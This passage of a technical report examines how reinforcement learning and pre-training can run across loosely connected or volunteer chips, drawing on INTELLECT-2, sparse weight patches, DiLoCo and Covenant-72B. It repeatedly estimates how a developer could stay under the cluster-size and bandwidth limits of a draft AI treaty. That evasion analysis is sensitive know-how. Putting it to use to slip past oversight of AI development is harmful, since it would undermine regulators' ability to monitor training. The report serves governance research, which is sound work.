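|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 × 10^-7 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 × 10^-7 | Stable | 160 | 160 |
| 10^-7 | Stable | Stable | 320 |

Doubling the interval between broadcasts requires roughly halving the learning rate, because the product of the two determines whether a run is stable. The learning rate alone determines how soon an unstable run collapses, though the timings are coarse because Song, Xu and colleagues could detect a collapse only at a broadcast. Further runs confirmed the stability boundary. With 32 updates between broadcasts, runs with learning rates from 5 × 10^-8 to 8 × 10^-8 remained stable for about 1,400 updates.

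A developer with slow links can therefore often keep training stable by lowering the learning rate, though the model then learns more slowly. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model and 16 updates between broadcasts, the model improved more slowly at the lowest learning rate, but training did not collapse in about 800 updates. At the three higher rates, the model improved quickly before training collapsed after 64, 128 and 320 updates. An evader, or a researcher testing what evaders could do, might easily mistake the early gains for success.

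The exact boundary differs between systems. INTELLECT-2 used a learning rate of 3 × 10^-7 with rollouts at least 16 updates old. Its learning rate multiplied by the average age of its rollouts was about three times the value at which the Llama models collapsed, yet INTELLECT-2 improved. It was a larger model with different safeguards, including the extra cap on ratios and a strict limit on gradient size.

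Better corrections can allow training to tolerate longer delays. *GAC* (2026) describes a method that stabilises training by controlling how closely successive gradients align. With rollouts 16 updates old, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 53.7% on seven reasoning benchmarks, compared with 53.8% for on-policy training. Other methods designed for old data scored four to five points lower. At a delay of 32 updates, uncorrected GRPO collapsed completely, while GAC remained stable.

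Other researchers treat some rollouts or tokens as staler than others. *Stale but Stable* (2026) reports that a fixed clipping range becomes more brittle as staleness grows, and proposes a tighter limit for the tokens that differ most from what the current model would produce. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) distinguishes the age a rollout gains during generation from the age it gains while waiting for the trainer, and uses both to decide which rollouts to discard. On single-turn and multi-turn math tasks, this gave better scores than using every rollout and kept most of the speed of asynchronous training, although generating the discarded rollouts still used compute.

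Differences in problem difficulty can also make delay look more harmful than it is. In *DORA* (2026), 58.9% of rollouts from the newest weights were correct, compared with 55.6% of rollouts one update old. But harder problems lead to longer rollouts, and an update is more likely to arrive before a long rollout finishes. Among problems of similar difficulty, the gap was under 0.6 points. This comparison covers a delay of only one update, and it measures the quality of the rollouts rather than what the trainer learns from them.

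### Larger models and longer tasks

Staleness is greatest on long tasks. If an agent works on a task for two hours while the trainer makes an update every ten minutes, the first tokens are 12 updates old when the rollout ends, even if the network adds no delay. Such tasks are common in training AI agents, but most experiments on delay used math problems that a program could check.

Instability may also increase with model size. In tests by Jaghouar and colleagues, smaller models trained smoothly, while the gradients of two 32-billion-parameter models grew steadily. The randomness of the larger models' choices fell at first, then rose after about 150 steps until the models collapsed, as they did in every test run. Strict limits on the gradient postponed the instability but did not prevent it. The tests did not separate the effect of delay from that of model size, and at least one cause was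 unrelated to either, since a tool for speeding up the software made models of every size collapse.

The less stable of the two large models had already been through RL. Jaghouar and colleagues suspect that repeated rounds of RL make a model harder to train, though the evidence is a comparison of only two models. If they are right, it would slow down anyone applying more RL to a published reasoning model, the kind of modification that MIRI's draft treaty restricts most tightly.

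Results for a mixture-of-experts model are more encouraging for developers. Khatri and colleagues trained Llama 4 Scout, which has 16 experts and uses 17 billion parameters for each token, for about 50,000 chip-hours with a maximum delay of eight updates. It remained stable and outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth as much computing power.

Other versions of their recipe failed. GSPO, which calculates one ratio for a whole rollout, sometimes caused sudden drops in performance. Restarting from a saved copy fixed this for the 8-billion-parameter model but not for Scout. A standard GRPO recipe became unstable after 6,000 chip-hours, which Khatri and colleagues attribute to rollouts that reached the length limit, not to delay.

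Small numerical differences between workers and trainer also distort the ratio, even when the weights are identical. With the original recipe, Khatri and colleagues raised the limit of the score from 0.52 to 0.61 just by using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer. These differences might be larger in a project that combined different kinds of chips at many sites. INTELLECT-2's trainer recalculated the probabilities itself because those from the inference software were not reliable enough.

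These experiments show that models with up to a few tens of billions of parameters can learn from rollouts a few updates old, and often from rollouts 16 updates old. They leave open how a trillion-parameter model would behave over a long run on day-long tasks. Leading developers may know, but they publish few such comparisons.

### Why most weights stay the same

Sending less data would shorten the delay and make tolerance of staleness less important. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gave the first sign that this was possible. It found that RL changes only some of a model's weights, even when the trainer is free to change them all. According to Miahi and Belilovsky, the paper's comparisons of models before and after RL showed that only 5–30% of the weights had changed.

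The share of weights that change is much lower between one update and the next. Miahi and Belilovsky examined five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that about 99% of the weights that workers use stay exactly the same at each update. The gradient affects nearly every weight, but rounding hides most of the changes. The trainer stores a 32-bit master copy of each weight, while the model runs on a version rounded to 16 bits (BF16). A change must be at least about 1/256 of the weight to alter the rounded value.

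For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. At the learning rate Miahi and Belilovsky used, a typical update moves a weight by about 0.000003, so the workers' copy would change only after roughly 26 updates in the same direction. Until then, the small changes add up in the master copy.

The trainer can therefore send a patch containing only the new values and their positions. After applying it, the worker has exactly the same weights as if it had received the whole model, so the compression cannot reduce the quality of training. Miahi and Belilovsky tested this over the public internet with two 7-billion-parameter models, one learning math and the other programming, and both improved steadily. The patches averaged 108 MB, about 130 times smaller than the full 14 GB of weights.

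The patches remain small when training is delayed. With 32 updates between new sets of rollouts, more than 98.5% of the weights stayed the same at each update. A patch covering eight updates is larger than one covering a single update, but still contains less than 2% of the weights.

*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended the measurements to models with up to 671 billion parameters, including mixtures of experts. At least 98% of the weights stayed the same in every model, and 99.5% did in the largest. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the share was 99.4% in ordinary and asynchronous RL and 99.3% in RL on agent tasks. After further compression, the patches were 60 to 101 times smaller than the full weights. In a 500-step comparison, the average reward was 0.7381 with both patches and full broadcasts.

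In a mixture-of-experts model, almost all experts change a little at each update, even though each token uses only a few of them. In the 30-billion-parameter model, 98% of the expert weight blocks changed at every one of ten consecutive updates, though only at a small fraction of positions. The trainer would therefore save little by skipping unchanged experts, and has to look for changes one weight at a time.

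Hu and colleagues timed the method on a model with 106 billion parameters, using 128 H100s with the fast network features switched off. A broadcast took 2.26 seconds instead of 45.6. Even with those features off, the network carried about 23 GB/s per server, hundreds of times as much as the internet links in INTELLECT-2. For the 671-billion-parameter model, they measured how many weights changed but only projected the broadcast time, so the size of the patches is better established than the behaviour of a complete system at that scale.

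More compact number formats shrink the patches further. In the 30-billion-parameter model, 2.4% of the weights changed per update in a 16-bit format with finer gradations than BF16, 0.6% in BF16 and only 0.07% in an 8-bit format. Developers are adopting compact formats to save memory and time, which also makes the broadcasts smaller.

Tolerance of delay and small patches may reinforce each other. The lower learning rates that keep a model stable with old rollouts also produce smaller changes, more of which disappear in rounding. A developer who raised the learning rate to learn faster would therefore have to send more data, but in Miahi and Belilovsky's tests, rates above about 5 × 10^-6 made training unstable.

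### Dividing the trainer

Patches do not reduce the traffic inside the trainer, where chips exchange gradients. Miahi and Belilovsky therefore adapted DiLoCo, the pre-training method with infrequent exchanges, to RL. They added the same rounding test, so each group of chips sends only the changes large enough to alter the 16-bit weights and saves the rest for a later exchange.

The experiments tested this with four trainer groups and four models of up to 7 billion parameters, combining the changes every four or eight updates. The groups sent 3.6–5.2% of the values. For the largest model, this reduced each exchange from 30.5 GB to 1.77 GB. Progress was sometimes slower at first, but the final math scores were as good as with DiLoCo.

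Workers receive new weights only when the groups combine their changes, so their rollouts become staler the longer the groups train separately, which limits the interval between combinations. Miahi and Belilovsky chose intervals of four and eight updates because those were the longest they found that remained stable, whereas DiLoCo in pre-training works with intervals of hundreds of updates. Keeping a trainer 90% busy in their 7-billion-parameter example would take about 2.6 Gbit/s, thirteen times the 0.2 Gbit/s needed to send patches to workers. The trainer therefore remains the hardest part of an RL system to spread out, but it may not need to be in one place.

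### What this does to a fixed bandwidth limit

Any bandwidth limit rests on an assumption about how much data a developer has to send. For a trillion-parameter model with 16-bit weights, a full broadcast is 2 TB, and a patch a hundred times smaller is 20 GB. At INTELLECT-2's 590 Mb/s, sending the patch instead cuts the transfer time from 7.5 hours to about four and a half minutes. A link that was too slow for RL on a model of this size becomes fast enough without an upgrade. At MIRI's 25 Gbit/s threshold, the patch would take about six seconds.

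The 1 Mb/s cap between pods remains more effective. Sending a patch for the trillion-parameter model would still take almost two days, too long for frequent updates. For a model with 32 billion parameters, however, the time falls from about six days to less than an hour and a half. Scher and Thiergart allowed for hundredfold compression when they set this cap, but they applied it to pre-training gradients, not to RL weight broadcasts.

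Regulators could lower the bandwidth cap, but it is already below the 1.4 MB/s that Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate for running DeepSeek-R1 on 72 chips. At 1.4 MB/s, sending the full weights of a model with 671 billion parameters would take eleven days. With the share of changed weights that Hu and colleagues measured for a model of that size, a compressed patch would be about 17 GB and take less than three and a half hours to send. A cap set by treaty would therefore become less effective as compression improved, and lowering it enough to compensate could leave too little bandwidth for serving ordinary users.

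## Training and data-generation runs carried out over the internet

A few small companies have trained models over ordinary internet connections, often on chips that volunteers lent them. These runs are a tougher test of training on loosely connected chips than experiments inside a single fast cluster. The best-known example in reinforcement learning is INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that the American startup Prime Intellect released in May 2025.

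### How INTELLECT-2 learned from volunteers' chips

Jaghouar and colleagues at Prime Intellect started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model by the Chinese company Alibaba, and tried to make it better at math and programming. They collected 285,000 tasks whose answers a program could check, and a correct answer earned one point. They also wanted users to be able to set how long the model thinks, so each prompt included a target length, and a rollout lost 0.3 points for every 1,000 tokens over or under the target.

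A single trusted cluster made all the weight updates, although Prime Intellect described the run as globally decentralised. Only the rollouts came from elsewhere. Anyone could connect a machine to generate them, and Epoch AI puts the number of machines at more than 800. Jaghouar and colleagues thank only 18 contributors, two of whom appear to be team members, so a few owners probably supplied many of the machines.

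After each step, the trainer copied the new weights to a set of relay servers for the workers to download. It cut the file into pieces, so a worker could download the first pieces before the last had reached the relays. Each worker picked relays at random, favouring those that had recently been fast. The random choice kept the workers from all crowding onto the same relay. A worker with a corrupt copy discarded it and waited for the next version, because a second download would probably have arrived too late to be useful.

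In a trial run with short target lengths, the trainer had a full batch of 4,096 checked rollouts 22 minutes after the 14-minute weight broadcast ended. In the main run, with targets of up to 10,000 tokens, this took 29 minutes. The cycle of sending weights and collecting rollouts therefore lasted 36 minutes in the trial and 43 in the main run. Each training step took 21 or 22 minutes, so a two-step delay gave the workers 42 to 44 minutes, almost exactly what they needed, and the trainer's chips were rarely idle.

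The workers did about 4.5 times as much computing as the trainer, partly because the trainer discarded many of their rollouts. Each batch consisted of 16 rollouts for each of 256 problems. If all 16 rollouts for a problem earned the same score, they provided no training signal, so the trainer discarded that group and the workers generated more until the batch was full.

INTELLECT-2 was a small run. At 22 minutes per step, it could have completed about 900 steps in two weeks. If the rollouts averaged 10,000 tokens, the trainer and workers together used at most roughly 4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than half the post-training ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. A worker needed only enough memory for 64 GB of weights and the rollouts in progress. A server with eight H100s has more than enough memory for that, and it has half the computing power at which the draft treaty would require registration.

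The network traffic might have attracted more attention than the chips. A worker that downloaded 62 GB every 22 minutes would receive about 4 TB a day, far more than an ordinary household does. Sending only the weights that changed, as Miahi and Belilovsky later did, would reduce this to tens of gigabytes a day.

### Checking the work of strangers

Prime Intellect could not assume that volunteers were honest. A worker might save money by running a smaller model, stopping its rollouts early or picking easy problems. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore used TOPLOC, a method in which the worker records a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values every 32 tokens. A trusted computer with the same weights then processes the finished text and compares its own values with the fingerprint. This check is up to 100 times faster than generating the text, because a model can process many existing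 tokens at once but must generate new ones one at a time. Making the fingerprints slowed the workers by only about 1%.

Other checks looked for cheating that the fingerprint could miss. A worker could write the text with a small model and then run it through the large one to produce a valid fingerprint, but the large model would assign suspiciously low probabilities to some of the tokens. To catch workers that cut the text short, the system required the model to have given at least a 10% probability to ending the text where it did. A fixed formula assigned problems to each worker, so workers couldn't choose the easy ones. A worker that failed a check lost its place and paid a penalty.

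A company or government that owned all its sites could leave most of this out, so using volunteers makes the task harder in that respect than it would be for a covert developer. But Prime Intellect did not have to hide, so it could advertise for help, publish its software and use public relay servers. It also coordinated the workers from a central service, which the team acknowledges could be a single point of failure. An evader would have to hide that service as well as the trainer.

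### A small gain over the starting model

INTELLECT-2 was only slightly better than QwQ-32B at the skills it had practised.

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (competition math) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME25 (competition math) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

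AIME24 has 30 problems, so a gain of 2.2 points is less than one extra correct answer per attempt. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because INTELLECT-2 was instructed to think for 10,000 tokens and QwQ-32B was not. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the lower IFEval score to training only on math and programming.

Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to Alibaba's earlier RL training of QwQ-32B, which was extensive and left little room for improvement. This is plausible. Scores on the training tasks rose significantly during the run, so the model was learning something. But the same pattern could appear if the run was too short or if slow links made learning less effective. Telling these explanations apart would require training QwQ-32B on the same tasks in a single cluster, and they do not report such a run. The best reason to think that the delay did little harm comes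 from the controlled experiments, in which models learned normally from rollouts a few steps old.

Smaller models had learned to keep their thinking to a target length in earlier tests, but INTELLECT-2 improved too slowly to do so by the end of training, and the attempt mostly failed. INTELLECT-2 is therefore good evidence that RL can run over the internet for two weeks without wasting much of the trainer's time, but much weaker evidence that an evader could gain important new capabilities this way.

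### Synthetic data from borrowed servers

Generating synthetic data is simpler because it needs only workers, and Prime Intellect did this before it attempted RL. Its *SYNTHETIC-1 Release* (2025) presents two million solutions to math, programming and science problems, which DeepSeek-R1 generated on servers supplied by contributors around the world. The company limited each solution to 12,000 tokens, so the total is at most 24 billion. Programs or a second model graded the solutions, and about 900,000 were good enough to train on. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on this data did better at most tasks than a similar model trained on 114,000 examples, but worse at Python competitions.

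Each of these servers held eight H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. Together the eight chips have 1,128 GB of memory, just below the draft treaty's limit of 1,280 GB, and about half the computing power the treaty allows. An unregistered server of this kind could therefore run DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest open models of early 2025, on its own.

Prime Intellect puts its volunteers' contribution at 60,000 exaFLOP, or 6 × 10^22 FLOP, but most of that was probably unused capacity. DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter, so generating 24 billion tokens takes less than 2 × 10^21 FLOP. The rest presumably reflects idle time, the inefficiency of generating text, and some grading. An inspector who multiplied the number of chips by their running hours could get a total thirty times higher than one who counted the operations.

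The next project was larger and used more varied hardware. According to Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025), 1,253 chips joined within three days and produced four million solutions. The chips included 392 H200s and 344 H100s in servers of eight, along with many gaming cards. The H100s and H200s alone had 46 times the computing power that MIRI's draft treaty allows in an unregistered cluster, but each server had only half that limit.

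Contributors could help run DeepSeek-R1 even if their machines were too small to hold it. The software divided the model's layers among several machines, and each passed its intermediate results to the next over the internet. To limit delays, the software grouped machines that were near one another and similarly fast. One standard arrangement used two servers with eight A100s or H100s each. A limit on memory at each site therefore does not strictly limit the size of the model.

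Fraud was not a serious obstacle either. Prime Intellect reports that its checks wrongly penalised workers 37 times across the four million solutions, and that checking an answer took about a twenty-fifth as much compute as generating it again.

### Why INTELLECT-3 matters

When Prime Intellect released SYNTHETIC-2 in July 2025, it said it would use the data for its next distributed RL run and expected state-of-the-art results. But it trained its next large model, INTELLECT-3, in a single cluster. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for each token. Prime Intellect started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a model by the Chinese company Z.ai, and used 512 H200s on a 400 Gbit/s network for two months, including preliminary tests.

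Neither Prime Intellect's technical report nor its release post, *INTELLECT-3*, explains why the company used one cluster. The post calls asynchronous RL the only practical way to train efficiently on long agent tasks, so the company apparently still believed in the method. The order of the work may partly explain the choice. Before RL, the model learned to imitate more than 200 billion tokens of worked examples. All 512 chips pooled their gradients during that stage, which requires a fast network. Once the company had such a cluster, it could continue with RL on the same machines.

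The RL stage made little use of the network between rollout workers. Senghaas and colleagues used 16 servers as the trainer and 44 as workers. They first connected the workers with a standard method, but adding more servers soon stopped helping. They then ran the servers without synchronising them, and output grew in proportion to the number of servers. Each worker on its own would have fallen below the limits in the draft treaty. The trainer, with 128 chips, had about eight times the computing power the treaty allows.

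The workers could probably have been somewhere else. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up 212 GB, which would take about 48 minutes to send at INTELLECT-2's 590 Mb/s. Each training step took 25 minutes, so new weights would have arrived about two steps late. Senghaas and colleagues discarded only rollouts that spanned more than eight versions of the model, which suggests they could have tolerated the extra delay, especially if they had sent only the changed weights. The workers also relied on software that ran thousands of programs in isolated environments and responded within milliseconds, but a developer could install such environments at each site.

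INTELLECT-3 outperformed Z.ai's finished version of the same base model, scoring 90.8 against 84.6 on AIME24 and 69.3 against 61.5 on LiveCodeBench. This gives some support to the explanation that INTELLECT-2's gains were small because its base model had less left to learn than INTELLECT-3's. But INTELLECT-3 also had far more concentrated hardware and a much longer development period, which may also have helped.

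Prime Intellect had more experience with internet-based RL than almost anyone and already had the necessary software, but it still chose to use one cluster. This suggests that developers prefer a single cluster when they can rent enough chips in one place. A developer facing a cluster-size limit would have a stronger reason to accept the inconvenience of using dispersed chips.

Price can be another reason to use scattered chips. *Prime Intellect*, a page by the cloud company Nebius, describes how the startup of that name runs rollouts on all the clusters it has available and combines the results for central training. This lets it use machines that no customer has reserved. *AuroraRL* (2026) makes a similar case for universities and small companies, which can rent scattered chips more cheaply than a large cluster. The system has one trainer and sends remote workers only the changes to the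 weights. It gives each worker a deadline and passes the job to another if no rollouts arrive in time. *HetRL* (2025) addresses how to divide an RL run among chips when both the chips and the links between them vary in speed.

As of December 2025, Epoch AI considered INTELLECT-2 the largest decentralised RL run to date. It expected INTELLECT-3's success to help make larger ones possible, since the same software can run across several clusters.

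### Pre-training catches up

Prime Intellect has argued that RL for reasoning models is even better suited to decentralised training than pre-training is. This advantage would have been very large in 2023, when most pre-training over slow links was still experimental. It has since shrunk, mainly because of DiLoCo and its successors.

When the separate groups of chips in a DiLoCo run are due to pool their progress, each calculates how far its weights have moved since the last exchange:

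change of group *m* = shared weights at the start − weights of group *m* at the end

The groups average these changes and apply the result to the old shared weights as if it were one large gradient. They do this with momentum, so part of each update carries over into the next. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, this step produces a much better model than simply averaging the groups' weights would.

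Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, at the end of 2024. At its peak, the run had 14 servers with eight H100s each. The servers trained for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes, and then exchanged their changes to the model's weights as 8-bit numbers. Each exchange took 8.3 minutes, while the chips waited.

A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, reduces the wait by exchanging one part of the model at a time while training continues. According to Epoch AI, it needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of conventional training when it uses 4-bit numbers.

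More groups still make learning less efficient. Epoch AI calculates that 10,000 groups would need about six times as much computing as a single cluster, if each further eightfold increase reduces efficiency as much as going from one group to eight. Nobody has tested DiLoCo with close to that many groups. Adding rollout workers in RL has no equivalent penalty, because all the rollouts go to the same trainer.

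Google's Decoupled DiLoCo lets each group of chips train at its own speed. The groups send parts of their models to a central program, which combines them once enough groups have sent theirs, waiting briefly for slower ones if there is time to spare. The program gives more weight to groups that have processed more text, and a group that has failed can catch up later.

The main aim was to cope with hardware failures. If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 2.4 million chips has a failure about every 13 seconds. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* estimates from simulations that conventional training on such a cluster would do useful work 40% of the time, even if it could continue without the broken parts. Dividing the chips into 16 separate groups raises the estimate to 86%. Google's real experiments used thousands of chips and produced models that performed about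 as well as conventionally trained ones. Large developers may therefore adopt loosely connected pre-training for reliability, whatever regulators do.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Google used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. The links carried 2 to 5 Gbit/s, well below the 25 Gbit/s that defines a cluster in the draft treaty. Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres about 1,000 km apart at more than 96% of the speed it had achieved in one. That run shows that distance is manageable for large models, but it did not use the open internet.

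### Covenant-72B

A pre-training run is the strongest challenge to the idea that RL is unusually suited to loosely connected chips. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) describes how volunteers trained a 72.7-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. At six operations per parameter per token, this took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, probably more than ten times as much as INTELLECT-2. Unlike INTELLECT-2, the run had no central trainer, and every participant updated its own copy of the weights.

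Each participant had at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips and trained for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, before exchanging weight changes with the others. To make the exchange smaller, it divided the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block. It used two bits for each number sent and 12 for its position, which averages 14 bits for every 64 weights, about 146 times less than sending every change at 32 bits. It saved whatever it left out and added it to later changes, so small changes in a consistent direction eventually reached the others.

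Each participant uploaded about 2 GB of compressed changes and downloaded those of up to 19 others, which came to about 38 GB. The exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time.

Lidin and colleagues say that each node could upload at no more than 110 Mb/s and download at no more than 500 Mb/s. But receiving 38 GB in 70 seconds requires about 4.3 Gb/s. The numbers roughly fit if the limits applied to each of a participant's eight chips. If so, the connections were several times faster than those in INTELLECT-2, but still far slower than a data-centre network.

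| Run | Stage | Parameters | Computing between exchanges | Waiting per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Pre-training | 10 billion | 38 minutes | 8.3 minutes |
| INTELLECT-2 | RL | 32 billion | About 22 minutes | Almost none |
| Covenant-72B | Pre-training | 72.7 billion | 20 minutes | 70 seconds |

Covenant-72B's model was more than twice as large as INTELLECT-2's, but each participant received less data per exchange than the 62 GB that an INTELLECT-2 worker downloaded. The comparison favors Covenant-72B because INTELLECT-2 did not compress its broadcasts. With patches, RL would again need much less data than pre-training. Still, a regulator can no longer count on pre-training needing much more bandwidth than RL. A link limit that allows RL with full broadcasts may also allow compressed pre-training.

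RL keeps a clearer advantage in memory. In pre-training, every participant has to store gradients and running averages as well as the weights, which usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter. Covenant-72B would need almost 1,200 GB for this, while a rollout worker for the same model would need about 145 GB for the weights, or less in a compact format. A participant's eight B200s had the computing power of about 18 H100s and more than 1,400 GB of memory, slightly above both limits in the draft treaty. An evader might stay below the limits by moving some data to ordinary memory, as Lidin and colleagues did, but a much larger model would not fit.

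The project was open, and at least 70 participants contributed at some point, but Lidin and colleagues accepted at most 20 at a time, with an average of 16.9. Under their method, each additional participant adds 2 GB to what every other participant has to download. INTELLECT-2's workers didn't need each other's data, so more could join without adding to any one worker's traffic.

The finished model, Covenant-72B, scored about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as much text. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1 and Llama 2 scored 65.6. It did worse on some other tests, such as HellaSwag, where it scored 80.6 and Llama 2 scored 84.3. The similar scores do not show that training over the internet was equally efficient, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and Covenant-72B had better training data. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge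 that the comparison is not fully controlled.

Other internet runs have produced much weaker models. Consilience, which has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, scored 24.2 on MMLU in the same comparison, no better than guessing on a test with four possible answers per question. Size and computing power alone are therefore a poor guide to how capable a model from a dispersed run is.

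### The distance to the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet pre-training runs had used about 1,000 times less computing power than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. The largest active network it found was Covenant AI's, which trained Covenant-72B and was about 300 times less powerful than a leading data centre.

Epoch AI calculates that the computing power of decentralised runs increased 600,000-fold after 2020, or about 20-fold per year, while frontier training grew about fivefold per year. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. But recent growth looks slower. INTELLECT-1 used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP at the end of 2024, and Covenant-72B used eight times as much some 15 months later. This is roughly fivefold per year, no faster than the frontier. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but they are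 a reason not to expect the gap to close that soon.

Epoch AI thinks that bringing together enough chips will be a bigger obstacle than bandwidth. INTELLECT-1 used only two simple ways of saving bandwidth, and combining newer ones could in theory allow runs with about 64 times as much computing power. Epoch AI uses two earlier projects to gauge what is possible. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins, reached 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second at its peak. An AI network with that speed could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, similar to the training of GPT-4. Bitcoin's machines and buildings are worth about $30 billion, which would pay for a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

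Epoch AI thinks decentralised networks could grow by 30 to 3,000 times but are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. It also expects the largest AI companies to avoid training over the internet, because they can afford more efficient data centres.

This forecast concerns volunteers and startups, and it may not apply to a state or rich company that already has the chips and wants to evade a limit. Such a developer would not need to recruit strangers and could lease better connections, but it would have to keep hundreds or thousands of sites secret, which none of the public projects has tried. So far, both RL and pre-training have worked over the internet with tens to hundreds of machines. These runs have not produced a model that competes with the frontier, and any claim about whether the methods would remain efficient with a thousand times as much hardware is still an extrapolation.

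However, a cluster-size limit can fail long before dispersed training reaches the frontier. Covenant-72B used almost half the computation that MIRI's draft treaty would allow for any pre-training run, and 48 times the level at which monitoring would begin. A network as powerful as Folding@home would exceed the treaty's pre-training ceiling in about five days.

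## Measurements of how much inference depends on fast links between nearby chips

Rollout workers need almost no data from one another, but a worker that runs a large model is a group of chips that exchange data for every token they produce. This is the main objection to the idea that RL can avoid cluster-size limits. If efficient inference takes dozens of chips on very fast links, a rule that keeps groups small would make rollouts expensive wherever the workers are.

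### What a worker has to hold

A worker needs fast memory for the model's weights and the key-value cache. When the model generates a token, its layers use intermediate results from all the earlier tokens. Recalculating these each time would be very slow, so the chips store them in the cache. Each rollout in progress needs its own cache, which grows with every token.

The size of the cache depends heavily on the model's design. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives 516 KB per token for Llama 3.1 405B and 70 KB for DeepSeek-V3, which compresses its cache. The cache for a 100,000-token rollout therefore takes up about 52 GB with Llama and 7 GB with DeepSeek-V3.

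A model with a trillion parameters needs 1,000 GB of memory at one byte per parameter. The table shows how much memory remains on 80 GB chips such as the H100 and on Nvidia's newer 288 GB B300. The last column assumes a cache as compact as DeepSeek-V3's.

| Chips in the worker | Total memory | Left for the cache | Rollouts of 100,000 tokens at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 with 80 GB | 1,280 GB | 280 GB | 40 |
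| 4 with 288 GB | 1,152 GB | 152 GB | 21 |
| 8 with 288 GB | 2,304 GB | 1,304 GB | 185 |
| 72 with 288 GB | 20,736 GB | 19,736 GB | 2,800 |

Real workers hold somewhat fewer rollouts, because software and temporary results also take up memory. The first two rows show roughly the largest groups of these chips that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unregistered. Both can run the model, but these groups of 16 and four chips hold two to five rollouts per chip, compared with 39 per chip in a group of 72.

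### How chips share one copy

Engineers have two main ways to divide a copy of a model within a worker. In tensor parallelism, every chip holds a slice of each weight matrix and calculates part of each result. The chips then have to add up their parts, up to twice per layer for every token. In expert parallelism, which suits mixture-of-experts models, each chip holds different experts. Tokens travel to the chips that hold the experts they need, and the results return. *ElasticMoE* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has 256 experts in a layer and chooses eight for each token. Developers often combine the two methods.

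Expert parallelism moves a lot of data between chips. By Zhao and colleagues' figures, DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to nine experts per layer, including one that processes every token. For each expert, the chips send about 7,000 numbers at one byte each and receive as many back at two bytes each. That comes to 189 KB per token per layer, or 11.5 MB per token across all 61 layers. If all of this had to cross a 25 Gbit/s link, the system could process only about 270 tokens per second, while a server with eight H100s can produce more than 20,000. An evader therefore can't build an efficient worker by spreading experts across sites.

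Sharing one copy of a model among more chips saves time because the chips spend much of their time reading weights from memory when the model writes text. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) explain this in *InferenceX v2* using DeepSeek-R1, which has roughly 670 billion weights. When 32 chips share one copy, each reads about 21 billion weights per pass, compared with about 84 billion when the same chips form four groups of eight, each group with its own copy. The larger group also has more room for caches, so it can work on more texts at once and produce more tokens each time it reads the weights.

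### Sixteen H100s against seventy-two

DeepSeek runs its own service this way. According to DeepSeek (2025), each server of eight H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links, produced 14,800 output tokens per second. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, citing the same description, reports that the service generated 168 billion output tokens over 24 hours and that each text grew by only 20–22 tokens per second.

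The most useful test for a 16-chip limit comes from the team behind SGLang, an open-source program for running models. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes how the team ran DeepSeek-V3 on H100s in ordinary eight-chip servers joined by InfiniBand, a fast data-centre network. In one arrangement, 16 chips shared each copy of the model by tensor parallelism. In another, 72 chips shared one copy by expert parallelism and only generated text, while other chips processed the prompts. With 2,000-token prompts, the 72-chip group generated 22,282 tokens per second per server, 5.2 times the rate of the 16-chip group.

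The draft treaty allows up to 16 H100s without registration, but the factor of 5.2 probably overstates the effect of such a limit, because the smaller groups ran older software and were less carefully tuned. The team attributes the gain in reading prompts, up to 3.3 times, largely to better software, and the gain in writing largely to batches four times as large. The larger batches are an advantage of size, since spreading the weights over more chips leaves more memory free on each. The weights fill about 42 GB of each chip's 80 GB in a group of 16, compared with about 9 GB per chip, plus any duplicated parts, in a group of 72.

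This test also shows that efficient inference does not require a large scale-up domain. The fastest links connected chips only in groups of eight, and the rest of the traffic used InfiniBand. A rule that shrank scale-up domains but left the ordinary data-centre network alone would not have affected this system, whereas a cluster-size limit or a pod restricts every fast connection.

### Eight-chip servers against racks

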